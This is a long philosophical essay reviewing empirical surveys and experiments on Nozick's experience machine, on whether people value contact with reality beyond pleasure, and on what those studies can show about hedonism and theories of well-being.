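Hindriks and Douven also tested a machine that would save people from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. They found that 26% accepted it, slightly fewer than the 29% who accepted the ordinary machine. The rescue from such a future should have been much more attractive than a mere improvement to a decent life, and both a hedonist and Rowland would expect more people to accept it.

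In De Brigard's study, 87% of students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison. That is about 60 percentage points more than the share of Hindriks and Douven's participants who chose a pleasant illusion over an unpleasant real life. De Brigard's students were asked to imagine that they already lived in the machine, whereas Hindriks and Douven's participants would have had to enter it. We would expect this gap if people prefer their present life, whether from status quo bias or for good reasons.

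The difference could also come from how easily people can imagine the alternative. A maximum security prison in West Virginia is easy to picture, but "unpleasant experiences" are vague, and someone whose life is going reasonably well may not believe that nearly all of it is about to become unpleasant. Participants would then have compared the machine with their ordinary future, and would probably have given about the same answers as before. This would also explain why depression could matter in Weijers's first survey although a stipulated future of misery made no difference here, since depressed people don't have to imagine what it is like to be unhappy.

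### Pleasure and nothing else

*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) argues that even if most people accepted some version of the machine, this would not show that they were open to hedonism. Nozick's machine and its later variants offer a life rich in opportunities as well as pleasure, so a person inside might still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. For example, a mathematician in the tank could prove a theorem, and the proof would be valid even though her desk and colleagues were simulated. She could accept the machine because it would give her more time for mathematics.

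Inglis described a future in which everyone experiences nothing but pure pleasure. Only 5.3% of participants at a Chinese university called this a future to aim for. She argues that this widespread rejection supports Nozick's assumption that most people are not satisfied with hedonism.

Inglis's scenario addresses a gap in the earlier surveys. Someone who holds a mental state theory other than hedonism may value understanding or variety as well as pleasure, and so might enter Nozick's machine but reject Inglis's. If so, finding that few people accept a future of pure pleasure would count against hedonism but not against mental state theories in general. It also would not show whether people value contact with reality, because Inglis's future lacks both real achievements and the experience of achieving anything.

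But the word "universal" changes the question. A theory of well-being is about what is good for each person, whereas a future may be worth aiming for, or not, for other reasons. Participants may have thought about the end of science and art, people being forced into the machine, or who would have children. A hedonist about well-being can share these concerns and still think that each person in the machine has an excellent life. Inglis presents hedonism as a theory of value, which is broader than a theory of well-being. Her result is better evidence about what people want for humanity than about what they think is good for an individual.

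Asking about everyone may also encourage people to treat the question as a moral one. In three experiments, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and his colleagues had participants judge the same actions either as morally good or bad or as practically or hedonically good or bad. The moral judgements were faster and more extreme, and participants were more inclined to apply them to everybody. If a universal future prompts the same kind of judgement, we would expect people to reject it especially strongly. But it also removes the guilt of abandoning people who need help, since nobody remains outside. It is therefore hard to know how much asking about everyone lowered the result.

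Describing the pleasure as "pure" raises other difficulties. Many people will expect unbroken pleasure to soon become boring, although boredom is unpleasant and a bored person would no longer be experiencing pure pleasure. Refusing for that reason is a case of imaginative resistance. Pure pleasure is hard to imagine because pleasure usually comes as part of something else, such as a meal or a conversation. Some religious mystics have described ecstasy that seemed to fill their whole mind, but most participants will never have felt anything like it. They may picture an empty stupor instead of the best feeling anyone has ever had.

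The emptiness might also be a legitimate objection. A person who feels only pleasure has no thoughts, plans or memories in mind, and it isn't obvious that she is still the same person in any sense she would care about. Inglis's subtitle asks whether the machine is "suicide or nirvana". If participants saw it as suicide, they may have rejected it because they thought nobody would be left to enjoy it, which would be compatible with hedonism. If they thought they would survive and still judged the life poor, the result would count against hedonism much more directly.

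A better test would vary the two features separately. Researchers could randomly assign participants to consider either pure pleasure or a rich simulated life, for either one volunteer or all of humanity. They could ask what is best for the people inside separately from whether this future is worth aiming for. If acceptance stayed near 5% for a single volunteer, moral worries about humanity could not explain the rejection. If it rose sharply, most of Inglis's participants would seem to have been rejecting a future for humanity rather than a theory of well-being.

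Because researchers asked different questions of different groups, a higher figure in this table need not mean that people care less about reality.

| Study | Scenario | Sample | Question asked | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Machine for one person, with family and friends still in the real world | 140 US adults online | What is the best thing for you to do for yourself? | 42% |
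| Weijers | The same machine, after family and friends have entered their own | 101 US adults online | What is the best thing for you to do for yourself? | 68% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine that makes life almost exclusively pleasurable | Survey participants | Whether to plug in | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine that prevents an almost exclusively unpleasant future | Survey participants | Whether to plug in | 26% |
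| Hindriks and Douven | Pill that makes life almost exclusively pleasurable | Survey participants | Whether to start taking it | 53% |
| Inglis | Pure pleasure for everyone | Participants at a Chinese university | Whether this is a future to aim for | 5.3% |

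## Comparing lives that feel equally good

In most of the surveys so far, the machine offered more pleasure than reality did. People who accept such an offer may think that reality doesn't matter, or only that it matters less than the extra pleasure. To separate these views, some philosophers compare a real life with a life in the machine that feels equally good. Hedonists must say that neither life is better for the person who lives it, so anyone who thinks the real one is better disagrees with hedonism.

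### From a choice to a comparison

Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, wanted philosophers to take hedonism more seriously, and he stated the objection as a comparison of two lives in order to answer it. Buscicchi (2021) describes them in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The other feels exactly the same from the inside, but the person spends it in an experience machine. Hedonists have to call the two lives equally good, and Crisp admitted that most of us will "recoil" from that claim.

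Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, considers this an improvement on Nozick's case, partly because it better avoids status quo bias. Readers judge two whole lives without having to imagine leaving their own. They also have less reason to worry that the machine will break, because the life in it felt just like the real one from beginning to end.

Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, built an argument on a similar pair. Adam has a good life of the sort available to people in Western countries. Bill has exactly the same experiences, but a robot connected him to a machine immediately after his birth. His mother died in childbirth, and she alone knew about the pregnancy, so nobody ever finds out that Bill exists. The machine runs without any human help. Lin argues:

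1. Adam's life is better for Adam than Bill's life is for Bill.
2. If hedonism is true, Adam's life is not better for him than Bill's is for Bill.
3. So hedonism is false.

Lin starts with a claim about well-being, so he avoids the disputed step from what people value to what is good for them. His argument doesn't depend on whether anyone would plug in, or why.

He does need a reason to believe that Adam's life is better, and he relies on intuition. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) make that step explicit. If the vast majority of reasonable people find it intuitive that Adam's life is better, and we have no good reason to think they are mistaken, then it is reasonable to believe that it is better. Surveys matter again in this expanded argument because they can measure how many people share the intuition.

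A convinced hedonist will reject Lin's first premise. Lin replies that this doesn't make the argument circular, since anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject one of its premises. An argument can also give us a reason to believe its conclusion even if it doesn't persuade opponents. Lin concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

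One weakness of Lin's example is that readers may rate Bill's life lower because they feel sorry for him. Lin needs Bill to have no real relationships, so in the story Bill is a motherless baby whom a robot plugs into a machine.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of Adam's life makes it better, because Adam has real friends, knowledge and achievements, and Bill has none of these. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp later imagined a machine that many people share. They make choices, form friendships and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro, which takes as much planning and skill as the real one. Crisp doubted that people in such a world would lack anything that matters to well-being, and he called Nozick's machine a distraction.

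His example is a good reason to doubt that physical surroundings matter in themselves, but it doesn't help hedonism much. If life in the shared machine is better than Bill's solitary one because it includes real friends, then something other than pleasure is still good for people. Crisp accepts that hedonism's real fault, if it has one, is leaving out such values. He adds that we can raise the question without a machine, by comparing two people who enjoy the same net pleasure but only one of whom knows a great deal.

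### Rowland's survey

Crisp and Lin assumed that most people would prefer the real life. Rowland tested this with 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, using a revised version of Weijers's half-and-half vignette about Boris. In the new version, half of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine and half in reality. He can't keep this arrangement, because he will die unless he chooses either a life in the machine or a life in reality. He knows that he will be equally happy and live equally long in either one. The machine is extremely safe and will not break down.

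Participants answered the same question as Weijers's students. Seventy-three (90%) chose the real life, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%, and eight chose the machine. Seven of those eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The usual complaint about this study is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist would want to say. In his encyclopedia entry on Nozick's machine, Buscicchi says that this mistake severely undermines the study. The choice was forced, but Rowland did consider the missing answer. Participants also had to explain their choice in writing, and Rowland reports in a footnote that only one of the 73 who chose reality thought it made no difference and would have told Boris to flip a coin.

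We can also estimate the number of indifferent participants without relying on what they wrote. Rowland expects people who see no difference to choose each option about equally often. Even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, we would expect only about eight more among those who chose reality. About 65 of the 81 participants, or 80%, would still have preferred the real life.

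This estimate fails if indifferent people tend to choose reality when they have to pick one of the two lives, and they may. The vignette makes the lives equal in nearly every other way, so participants who assume the question has a right answer will probably look for the remaining difference and choose reality because of it. A "no preference" option would have made this less likely.

Some participants may also not have believed that the lives were equally happy. A few who chose the machine evidently didn't, and some who chose reality may have expected Boris to be happier there. Rowland gives no count of such answers but says most participants explained that reality matters in itself.

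Crisp's and Lin's pairs of lives feel exactly alike, so if the real life is better, they count against every mental state theory. Rowland stipulated only that Boris's lives would be equally happy. Someone who thinks that some experiences are better than others that are equally pleasant could prefer one of his lives because it has more of the better experiences, although nothing in the vignette suggests that the real life does.

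### Valuing reality and still choosing the machine

When the two lives are equally happy, 90% of people prefer reality, yet 55% of Weijers's students chose the machine for Boris. To explain this difference, Rowland proposes "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism", the view that reality is good for us in itself but pleasure counts for more.

Suppose Dana and Eve each score the pleasure in a life from 0 to 100, then add a fixed number of points if the life is real. Dana adds 15 points and Eve adds 45.

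| Scenario | Pleasure in the machine | Pleasure in reality | Dana's choice | Eve's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland's Boris | 60 | 60 | Reality (75 to 60) | Reality (105 to 60) |
| Weijers's half-and-half Boris | 80 | 40 | Machine (80 to 55) | Reality (85 to 80) |
| De Brigard's prison | 60 | 10 | Machine (60 to 25) | Machine (60 to 55) |

If everyone were a Dana or an Eve, nearly all of them would choose reality in Rowland's survey, they would split in Weijers's, and they would avoid reality in De Brigard's, where it means prison. The actual results were roughly similar, with 90%, 45% and 13% respectively choosing reality. Hedonists can't easily explain why nearly everyone prefers one of two equally happy lives.

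The view doesn't easily explain the Monaco result or the responses to Nozick's own version. Dana would enter Nozick's machine if it were much more pleasant than her own life, but most of Weijers's students refused. To explain these results, we have to appeal to the other influences already discussed, such as attachment to friends or distrust of the machine, or suppose that more people are like Eve. Because Rowland doesn't say how much more pleasure counts, the view can fit almost any split in responses.

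It also matters whether reality can ever outweigh pleasure, because someone who values reality only as a tie-breaker will act like a hedonist in practically every real decision. A reader of Crisp's post makes this point about knowledge, asking what knowledge could be valuable enough to make up for a severe migraine.

Letting reality and other goods outweigh pleasure creates a different problem. Pummer describes a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain but plenty of knowledge and friendship. If we simply add up the goods, enough extra knowledge could make this life excellent, which seems wrong. We might therefore limit how good a life can be once it contains a certain amount of pain. But suppose we give huge and equal amounts of knowledge to two people, one just under that amount of pain and one exactly at it. The first person's life could become enormously better than the second's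 because of a tiny difference in pain, which Pummer also finds implausible. Hedonists avoid the problem because they don't count knowledge at all, so a critic who relies on intuitions about Adam and Bill also has to deal with intuitions that favour hedonism.

### The freebie objection

Rowland's survey has the same "freebie problem" as Smith's recreated world, since participants gave up nothing by choosing reality. Weijers argues in *The freebie problem* (2018) that comparisons of this kind can't show what people value. Buscicchi illustrates the objection with a choice between a house and the same house with health insurance. Almost everyone would take the insurance, but this shows only that they think it might be worth something. If they chose a medium-sized house with insurance over a big one without it, that would show the insurance matters to them.

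Now consider Clara, who is 95% sure that hedonism is true. She thinks there is a 5% chance that contact with reality is also good for people and that, if it is, it adds 20 points to a life. Both of Boris's lives contain 70 points of pleasure. The expected value of the real life is

0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × (70 + 20) = 71,

while the machine life is worth 70 whether or not hedonism is true. Clara should therefore choose reality for Boris, although she thinks it very probably makes no difference.

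David is certain that reality adds 20 points. He and Clara would give the same answer in Rowland's survey, but if the machine offered 75 points of pleasure, Clara would choose the machine and David would still choose reality. So the 73 votes could mean that people give reality some weight, or only that they are not certain it has none.

Weijers and Nicholls conclude that Lin's comparison probably can't teach us anything about the value of pleasure or reality. This goes too far, because choosing a life differs from judging that it is better. Clara should say that Boris should choose the real life, but that it probably isn't better. Lin's premise is about which life is better, so Clara would reject it. Weijers and Nicholls say that choosing a life and judging it better are equivalent in most cases, but someone who is hedging, as Clara is, can choose a life she doesn't think is better. Their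 objection is more serious for Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should do.

It's also unclear whether many participants were hedging. Buscicchi says he is arguing only that reality was the rational choice, not explaining why 90% chose it. Someone who was hedging might write something like "just in case", but most of Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself. People don't always know their own reasons, so this evidence is not conclusive.

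Buscicchi also argues against equal-pleasure comparisons on the grounds that similar ones would refute every major theory of well-being. If two people get what they want equally often but only one of them enjoys it, we would prefer the life with enjoyment, so it seems that satisfying desires can't be all that matters. The philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods, including life, knowledge, play and friendship. A life with all seven and pleasure seems better than one with only the seven, so his list must be incomplete. We could then keep adding goods until everything was on the list.

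But this regress starts only if we treat the slightest chance that something is valuable as proof that it is. Someone who judges that enjoyment makes a life better, and isn't just allowing for the possibility, has a reason to doubt a theory that ignores enjoyment. We can accept this about all the theories and still ask which of them conflicts with our firmest judgements. Nobody firmly judges that one more grain of sand in the world would make life better, so the list need not grow forever.

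### Does moral approval influence the answer?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, explain the preference for the real life differently. As Buscicchi reports, they object that only the real person in Crisp's comparison contributes to the world. On their account, we approve of the contribution and then mistakenly conclude that the real life was better for the person who lived it. This is plausible for Crisp's example, since a great novel and important scientific discoveries benefit many other people.

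The moral explanation is less plausible for Lin's case. Adam needn't have done anything remarkable, and Bill hasn't neglected anybody, because nobody knows he exists. Lin calls the explanation unreasonable. Rowland doesn't mention great achievements in the vignette either, and tells participants to consider only what is best for Boris himself. But people often ignore such instructions, and may still assume that an ordinary person in the real world does some good, while Bill and Boris would do none in a machine.

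We could reduce this influence by choosing a real life that benefits nobody else. Imagine a woman who lives alone on a remote island and spends her days watching birds, and another who has the same experiences in a machine. If people still thought the island life was better for the woman living it, they could hardly be giving her credit for helping others.

We could also let the person in the machine make the larger contribution. Suppose Bill works on medical problems in his simulated laboratory, and the machine sends his results to real hospitals, where they save thousands of lives. Adam does the same work, but his results are lost. If people are judging by moral approval, they should think Bill has the better life. If they still preferred Adam's, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation would look much weaker. But a preference for Bill's life would not show that moral approval was responsible,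 because Bill also has a real achievement and some contact with reality.

Neither change would answer the freebie objection, because Clara could think only about what is good for Boris and still choose reality to be on the safe side.

### What each design can detect

Let *w* be the weight that a person gives to reality and *d* the extra pleasure that the machine offers, on the same scale. If nothing else influences the answer, the person chooses reality when *w* is greater than *d*. In an equal-pleasure comparison, *d* is zero, so any positive *w* is enough. These comparisons can show whether a person gives reality any weight, but they can't distinguish Dana from Eve. When the machine offers more pleasure, choosing reality shows that *w* is greater than *d*, but choosing the machine doesn't show whether *w* is small or zero.

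We therefore learn more from the two versions of the Boris vignette together than from either alone. If Rowland's participants and Weijers's students were alike, about 45% of people would choose reality even when the machine is far more enjoyable, and another 45% would choose it only when the difference in pleasure is smaller or absent. These estimates are rough because one group was recruited online and the other in university classes. To measure *w* more precisely, researchers would have to raise the machine's pleasure in steps and record the level at which each participant switches to the machine.

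Weijers and Nicholls propose asking participants to compare two finished lives, one spent entirely in a machine with very positive experiences and the other spent entirely in reality with slightly positive ones. Participants would rate from 1 to 10 how good each life was for the person living it, so they could give both the same score. Weijers and Nicholls think it would be reasonable to reject hedonism unless the vast majority rated the machine life higher. By this standard, the result of Weijers's half-and-half version, where only 55% chose a far more enjoyable machine, would count against hedonism.

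Even a trade-off can't fully separate how much people value reality from how sure they are that it has value. Clara's 5% chance of 20 points adds one point to the expected value of a real life. Someone certain that reality adds one point would therefore switch to the machine at the same threshold as Clara. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to ask how confident they are that reality makes a life better.

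## Judgements and paid choices about deception without a machine

People can live under an illusion without any machine. A partner may hide an affair for decades, or friends may only pretend to like someone. Researchers can ask about such lives without mentioning tanks or electrodes, or having participants imagine leaving everyone they know. In one experiment, the choices also had real consequences, because giving another person something genuine meant taking money from him.

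### The deceived businessman

The philosopher Shelly Kagan described the standard case in *Me and My Life* (1994). A businessman dies contented, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is a success. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him only so they could borrow the car, and his neighbours faked their respect because he gave to charity. His business partner was stealing from the company, which will soon go bankrupt.

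The businessman's case is much like Nozick's case of the deceived children, and it has some advantages over the experience machine. The businessman never chooses between two lives, so we don't have to worry that he prefers one only because he already has it. We also know more about being deceived, since most adults have been lied to and nobody has used a perfect machine.

That experience can also mislead us. People often discover that they have been lied to, so a reader may pity the businessman for a discovery that he never makes. His family and partner also treat him badly, and anger at them could make his life seem worse for him than it was. We can avoid this by imagining a scientist who dies believing, wrongly but through nobody's fault, that her most important project succeeded.

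Kagan considered the possibility that the businessman's *life* went badly although the *man* was doing well. On this view, something can benefit a person only by affecting their body or mind, and the hidden betrayals affected neither. A mental state theorist can therefore accept that something was wrong with the businessman's life. Survey questions about such cases need careful wording, since "Did he have a good life?" and "Was he well off?" may get different answers.

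### Happy, doing well, or leading a good life

*The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of studies by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron. Participants read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied, but only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. They rated him before and after learning of the deception. Depending on the study, they judged whether he was happy, was doing well, or had a good or enviable life.

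His state of mind mattered most however the question was worded. But the deception had more effect on whether participants thought he was doing well, or had a good or enviable life, than on whether they called him happy. In further studies, Kneer and Haybron combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Circumstances had a "sizeable" effect on judgements of well-being, though a much smaller one than state of mind.

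People still call the deceived man happy, but this does not support hedonism. Most of us use "happy" to describe how someone feels, and a critic of hedonism can agree that he feels wonderful. The ratings of how well he was doing are more relevant, and hedonists have to explain why those ratings fell. They might say that participants didn't believe the story, and assumed that a man whose whole family despises him must sometimes notice a cold look. But then participants should also have called him less happy.

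A hedonist could more plausibly object to the phrase "doing well", which can mean that someone's affairs are in good order, as when we say that a company is doing well. A man whose marriage is a sham could be doing badly in that sense no matter how he feels. Asking how well his life is going *for him* would make this reading less likely.

*The folk concept of the good life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) demonstrated a clearer problem with the phrase "good life" in a study of 283 participants from the United States. Each participant compared a morally good person with a bad one. In one pair, Simon owns a plantation in the early 1800s and keeps slaves in cruel conditions, while Bernard is a doctor who has cured many people. Both have close families and interesting hobbies, enjoy their days and sleep well at night. Other participants read about tribal warfare or a businessman whose work harms people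 in a distant country.

The table gives the difference between the good and bad characters' average ratings in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Statement participants rated | Difference between good and bad characters (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Is a morally good person | 2.03 |
| Is happy | 0.36 |
| Is doing well | 0.43 |
| Leads a good life | 1.02 |

Only about a quarter of participants accounted for the small differences for "happy" and "doing well". Most rated the slave owner exactly as happy as the doctor and thought he was doing just as well, but they did not think he led as good a life. Kneer and Haybron conclude that by "a good life" people usually mean one that is good in every way that matters, including morally. About a third of participants seem to have used the phrase more narrowly, since the characters' morality didn't change their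 answers.

In 1989 Nozick asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, and doubted that we would call the lives of the deceived children in his example wonderful. If readers understood those words as most of Kneer and Haybron's participants understood "good life", they could have answered no without thinking the illusion was bad for anyone's well-being.

Participants may also doubt stories with ordinary settings. In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (2023), Kneer and Haybron re-examine an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Phillips and his colleagues about Sarah, a nurse who feels good almost every day. Participants rated their agreement that Sarah and similar characters were happy on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.34 when the characters behaved well, as when Sarah helped sick children, and 5.44 when they behaved badly, as when she poisoned the children. Kneer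 and Haybron suspect that participants didn't believe a child killer could be so content. Their own examples therefore involve characters whose society approved of their cruelty to outsiders. People may find it easier to believe that such characters are content.

### How much pleasure counts

Bronsteen, Leiter, Masur and Tobia wanted to know how people weigh the three things that the main theories of well-being recommend: pleasure, fulfilled desires and objective goods. Leiter accepts Nozick's argument, Bronsteen and Masur reject it, and Tobia is undecided.

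The first study had 1,253 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each read one story about a man named Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player, and rated how well his life went for him, from 1 to 7. In the painter stories about pleasure, Richard is one of the most celebrated artists of his time and is very happy, neither happy nor sad, or sad throughout his life. In those about desires, he always wanted to be a painter, had no strong wishes, or wanted to be a professional athlete instead. In those about achievement, he is world famous, average or almost unknown, but in every version he is happy and doing what he wants.

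| What varied | Low | Neutral | High | Gain from low to neutral | Gain from neutral to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Fulfilled desires | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Pleasure, fulfilled desires and achievements all affected the ratings. Pleasure had the largest effect, mainly because sadness lowered the ratings so much. When Richard went from neutral to high, it hardly mattered which of the three he gained. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that happiness may matter most to someone who is miserable, and that the other goods may matter relatively more to someone who is comfortable. The scale may also hide differences at the top, because ratings near 6.7 out of 7 have little room to rise.

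If the suggestion is right, it could help explain why most people refuse Nozick's machine but few of De Brigard's students would leave theirs for a life in prison. Nozick offers extra pleasure to people whose lives are mostly tolerable, while the students had to consider a miserable life outside the machine. The suggestion fits Hindriks and Douven's results less well, since their participants were no more willing to enter a machine that would save them from an unpleasant future.

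The stories also don't separate the three goods perfectly. The sad painter feels that he has never lived up to his promise, which involves an unfulfilled desire as well as an unpleasant feeling. Some of the apparent effect of sadness may therefore come from the unfulfilled desire.

The second study, with 1,128 participants, set pleasure against the other goods. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, enjoys her students and goes bowling with her friends, but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she has the Paris life she wanted but is miserable. Other participants read about a happy person who has achieved little, or a very successful one who is unhappy.

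| The person is | Average rating of how well her life is going for her |
|---|---|
| Happy, without the life she wanted | 5.57 |
| Happy, without much success | 5.02 |
| Successful but unhappy | 3.89 |
| Living as she wanted, but unhappy | 3.71 |

The happy lives got clearly higher ratings on average, but we can't tell from these averages alone how much weight people give to each good. Jenny is unhappy all day, and her unhappiness may simply be further from average than her fame. Bronsteen and colleagues therefore put more trust in a regression, which also used participants' ratings of how happy, successful and satisfied each person was. In the comparison of happiness with success, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived happiness went with a rise of 0.57 standard deviations in the well-being rating, against 0.20 for perceived success. In the comparison with fulfilled desires, the figures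 were 0.66 for happiness and 0.09 for getting what one wants.

These figures may exaggerate how much happiness matters to people, since someone who thinks Jenny's life is going well may call her happier for that reason. Still, the studies make it hard to claim that ordinary people care little about pleasure. They also count against the idea that people are hedonists, because Richard's achievements raised his ratings even though he was happy in every version.

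Philosophers seem to judge differently from other people. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 13% accepted hedonism, 19% a desire-satisfaction theory and 53% an objective list theory. In the same survey, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine. Philosophers may have different intuitions, or they may have the same ones and give them up on reflection.

Neither of these studies involves deception, though. Richard knows whether he is famous, and Jenny knows that she isn't in Paris. Someone who holds the conditional value thesis that Hawkins describes, on which events benefit us only if we know about them, could give the same answers as most participants. The studies therefore don't test whether a fact can benefit a person who never learns of it.

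### Choosing what will make you less happy

Economists usually infer what is good for people from their choices, so it matters to them whether people choose what they expect to make them happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them greater subjective well-being, such as happiness or satisfaction with life. For example, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 but allowed only about six.

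People usually said they would choose the option that they expected to make them happier. But among people who made the same prediction about happiness, they were more likely to say they would choose an option if they expected it to give them more purpose, control over their lives or social status, or to make their families happier.

People say they would turn down happiness for a job, even when no strange machine is involved. This makes it less likely that people refuse to plug in only because they fear the tank or misunderstand the offer.

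But these choices show no more about well-being than the refusals do. A father who takes the tiring job so his children can go to university may think he is making his own life worse. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may misjudge what would make them happy. People in the two jobs would also know how much they earned and whether their families were happy, so the study doesn't show whether unnoticed facts matter to anyone.

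### Paying for a difference that nobody will notice

The economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte designed an experiment to address this problem and registered it as *Red or Blue Pill* (2023). They give the example of a taxpayer whose money may go to a cause he likes or to one he dislikes. Does it matter to his welfare which cause gets the money if he can never find out? We can't test this by letting him choose, because he would then know where the money went.

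If he paid to improve the odds that the money goes to the good cause, without learning the result, he would also become more confident that it had gone there, and might enjoy the thought. His payment would not show whether he valued the money going there or his belief that it had. Arrieta and Bolte therefore let someone else choose for him.

In their experiment, participants decide what another participant, whom they know as Alex, will receive. Alex will get two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth. Either both contain original handwritten notes to him from the authors, or both contain fakes. Alex strictly prefers the originals, but neither he nor anyone else could tell them apart. He will also receive an unexpected bonus.

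Participants put a price on the original notes by answering twelve questions. For instance, they choose between giving Alex the originals and giving him the fakes plus $1, then the fakes plus $2, and so on up to $50. Someone who picks the originals over the fakes plus $5, but not over the fakes plus $7, is willing to give up between $5 and $7 of Alex's money. Participants answer the questions once for a case in which Alex will learn which books he has, and once for a case in which he never will.

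*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, the abstract of a talk by Arrieta, sorts participants by what their choices imply about Alex's welfare. The dollar amounts in this table are invented to illustrate each view.

| What matters for Alex's welfare | Price if he will find out | Price if he will never know | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what is true | $8 | $8 | 42% |
| Only what he believes | $8 | $0 | 22% |
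| Both | $8 | $3 | 29% |

The remaining 7% do not fit any of these views. The first and last rows of the table together account for 71% of participants, who gave weight to a fact that Alex would never discover. Arrieta and Bolte take this as evidence that most people think welfare depends on more than beliefs. If the participants were judging Alex's welfare, these choices conflict with every mental state theory and with the requirement that something must enter a person's experience to benefit them.

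The 42% is puzzling, however. If Alex learns that his notes are fake, he will presumably be disappointed, so the originals should be worth more when he will find out. Participants who set the same price in both cases gave his disappointment no weight. It is hard to believe that so many people think pleasure is irrelevant to welfare, especially given Bronsteen and colleagues' results. Some may have followed a simple rule, such as "give Alex what he prefers", without considering how much good it would do him. Others may have overlooked the difference between the two cases, although Arrieta and Bolte planned to check participants' understanding with questions and to have people read their explanations.

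The view of the 29% who weighed both truth and belief is easier to recognise as a judgement about welfare. This group alone is larger than the 22% who judged by belief only.

### Separating truth, pleasure and accurate beliefs

Arrieta and Bolte also varied how likely Alex thought it was that he had the originals. This lets them test whether accurate beliefs have value, as a simple model can illustrate. Let *r* be the value to Alex of having the original notes, *p* the extra pleasure of knowing that he has them and not fakes, and *c* the value of an accurate belief. If Alex will find out which books he has, his belief will be accurate either way, so the originals are worth

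*r* + *p*.

If he will never find out, he feels the same either way, and *p* drops out. But the choice of books still affects how accurate his belief is. Suppose he thinks the chance that he has the originals is *q*. We can score the accuracy of this belief as *q* if he does have them and 1 − *q* if he doesn't. The originals are then worth

*r* + *c*(2*q* − 1).

Suppose a participant values Alex having the original notes at $4 and Alex having an accurate belief at $2.50. If Alex is 90% sure that he has the originals, giving them to him also makes his belief more accurate, so they are worth $6 to the participant. If he is only 10% sure, giving him the originals makes his belief less accurate, so they are worth only $2. A participant who cares about what Alex has, but not about whether he is mistaken, would set the same price in both cases.

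According to Arrieta's abstract, the average participant values accurate beliefs. Valuing them is closer to Nozick's idea of contact with reality than merely wanting Alex to get what he wants, because someone who receives original notes but believes they are fake has little contact with that reality.

### Does the price solve the freebie problem?

Rowland's participants gave up nothing by choosing reality, so a slight suspicion that it might matter was enough to decide their answers. Here, choosing the originals costs money. Suppose a participant is 95% sure that only experiences matter, and thinks that if other things matter too, the originals are worth $8 to Alex. She should be willing to give up 5% of $8, or 40 cents, but the smallest step in the price list is $1, so she will give him the fakes and the dollar. Someone who is only 50% sure would still pay up to $4 for the originals, so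 the amount people will pay depends on their confidence as well as their values.

The price also comes out of Alex's bonus, not the participant's own money. This suits the question, because the participant weighs one benefit to Alex against another. But people may be careless with money that isn't theirs, and Alex won't miss a bonus he never expected. If participants think he won't miss it, they may give up more of it than they would of their own wages.

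The stakes are also very small compared with Nozick's. Giving up $5 so that a stranger has real handwriting in his books is weak evidence about whether anyone should give up decades of bliss for real friends. The experiment is better at showing whether unnoticed facts matter at all than at measuring how much they matter.

### Reasons to pay that have nothing to do with welfare

A participant might give Alex the originals because she doesn't want to pass off a forgery. She might think this wrong even if it does Alex no harm, just as someone can think it wrong to read a friend's diary even if the friend never finds out. She might also believe that Alex is entitled to decide what he gets, whether or not it is good for him.

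Changing the gift would help separate these motives from concern for welfare. Suppose Alex prefers that a donation go to one charity rather than another, and he will never learn where it went. Nobody has to forge anything, so participants who mainly dislike fakes should no longer be willing to reduce his bonus. Participants could still be acting out of respect for Alex's wishes, so researchers could also ask them which outcome is better for Alex and compare their answers with their choices.

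Even if participants are thinking only of welfare, we can't tell whether they favour a desire-satisfaction theory or an objective list theory. They know that Alex wants the originals, so choosing the originals is consistent with both. Researchers could separate the two by telling some participants that Alex doesn't care who wrote the notes. Anyone who still paid for the originals would have to think that authenticity is good for Alex whether or not he wants it.

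### The experience machine question

Arrieta and Bolte planned to compare the paid choices with answers to three unpaid questions. In one, people answer yes or no to whether they would plug into an experience machine that could give them any desirable experience, "despite not being real". They are told that they would believe everything was really happening.

In another, John pays a $100 levy for victims of a flood he never hears about. He dislikes taxes but would gladly have given the money if he had known. Participants say whether the government has made him better or worse off. In the last, an art collective mixes an original Andy Warhol drawing, worth $20,000, with 999 perfect copies and sells them all for $250 each. Participants say whether the person who unknowingly gets the original is better off than with a copy.

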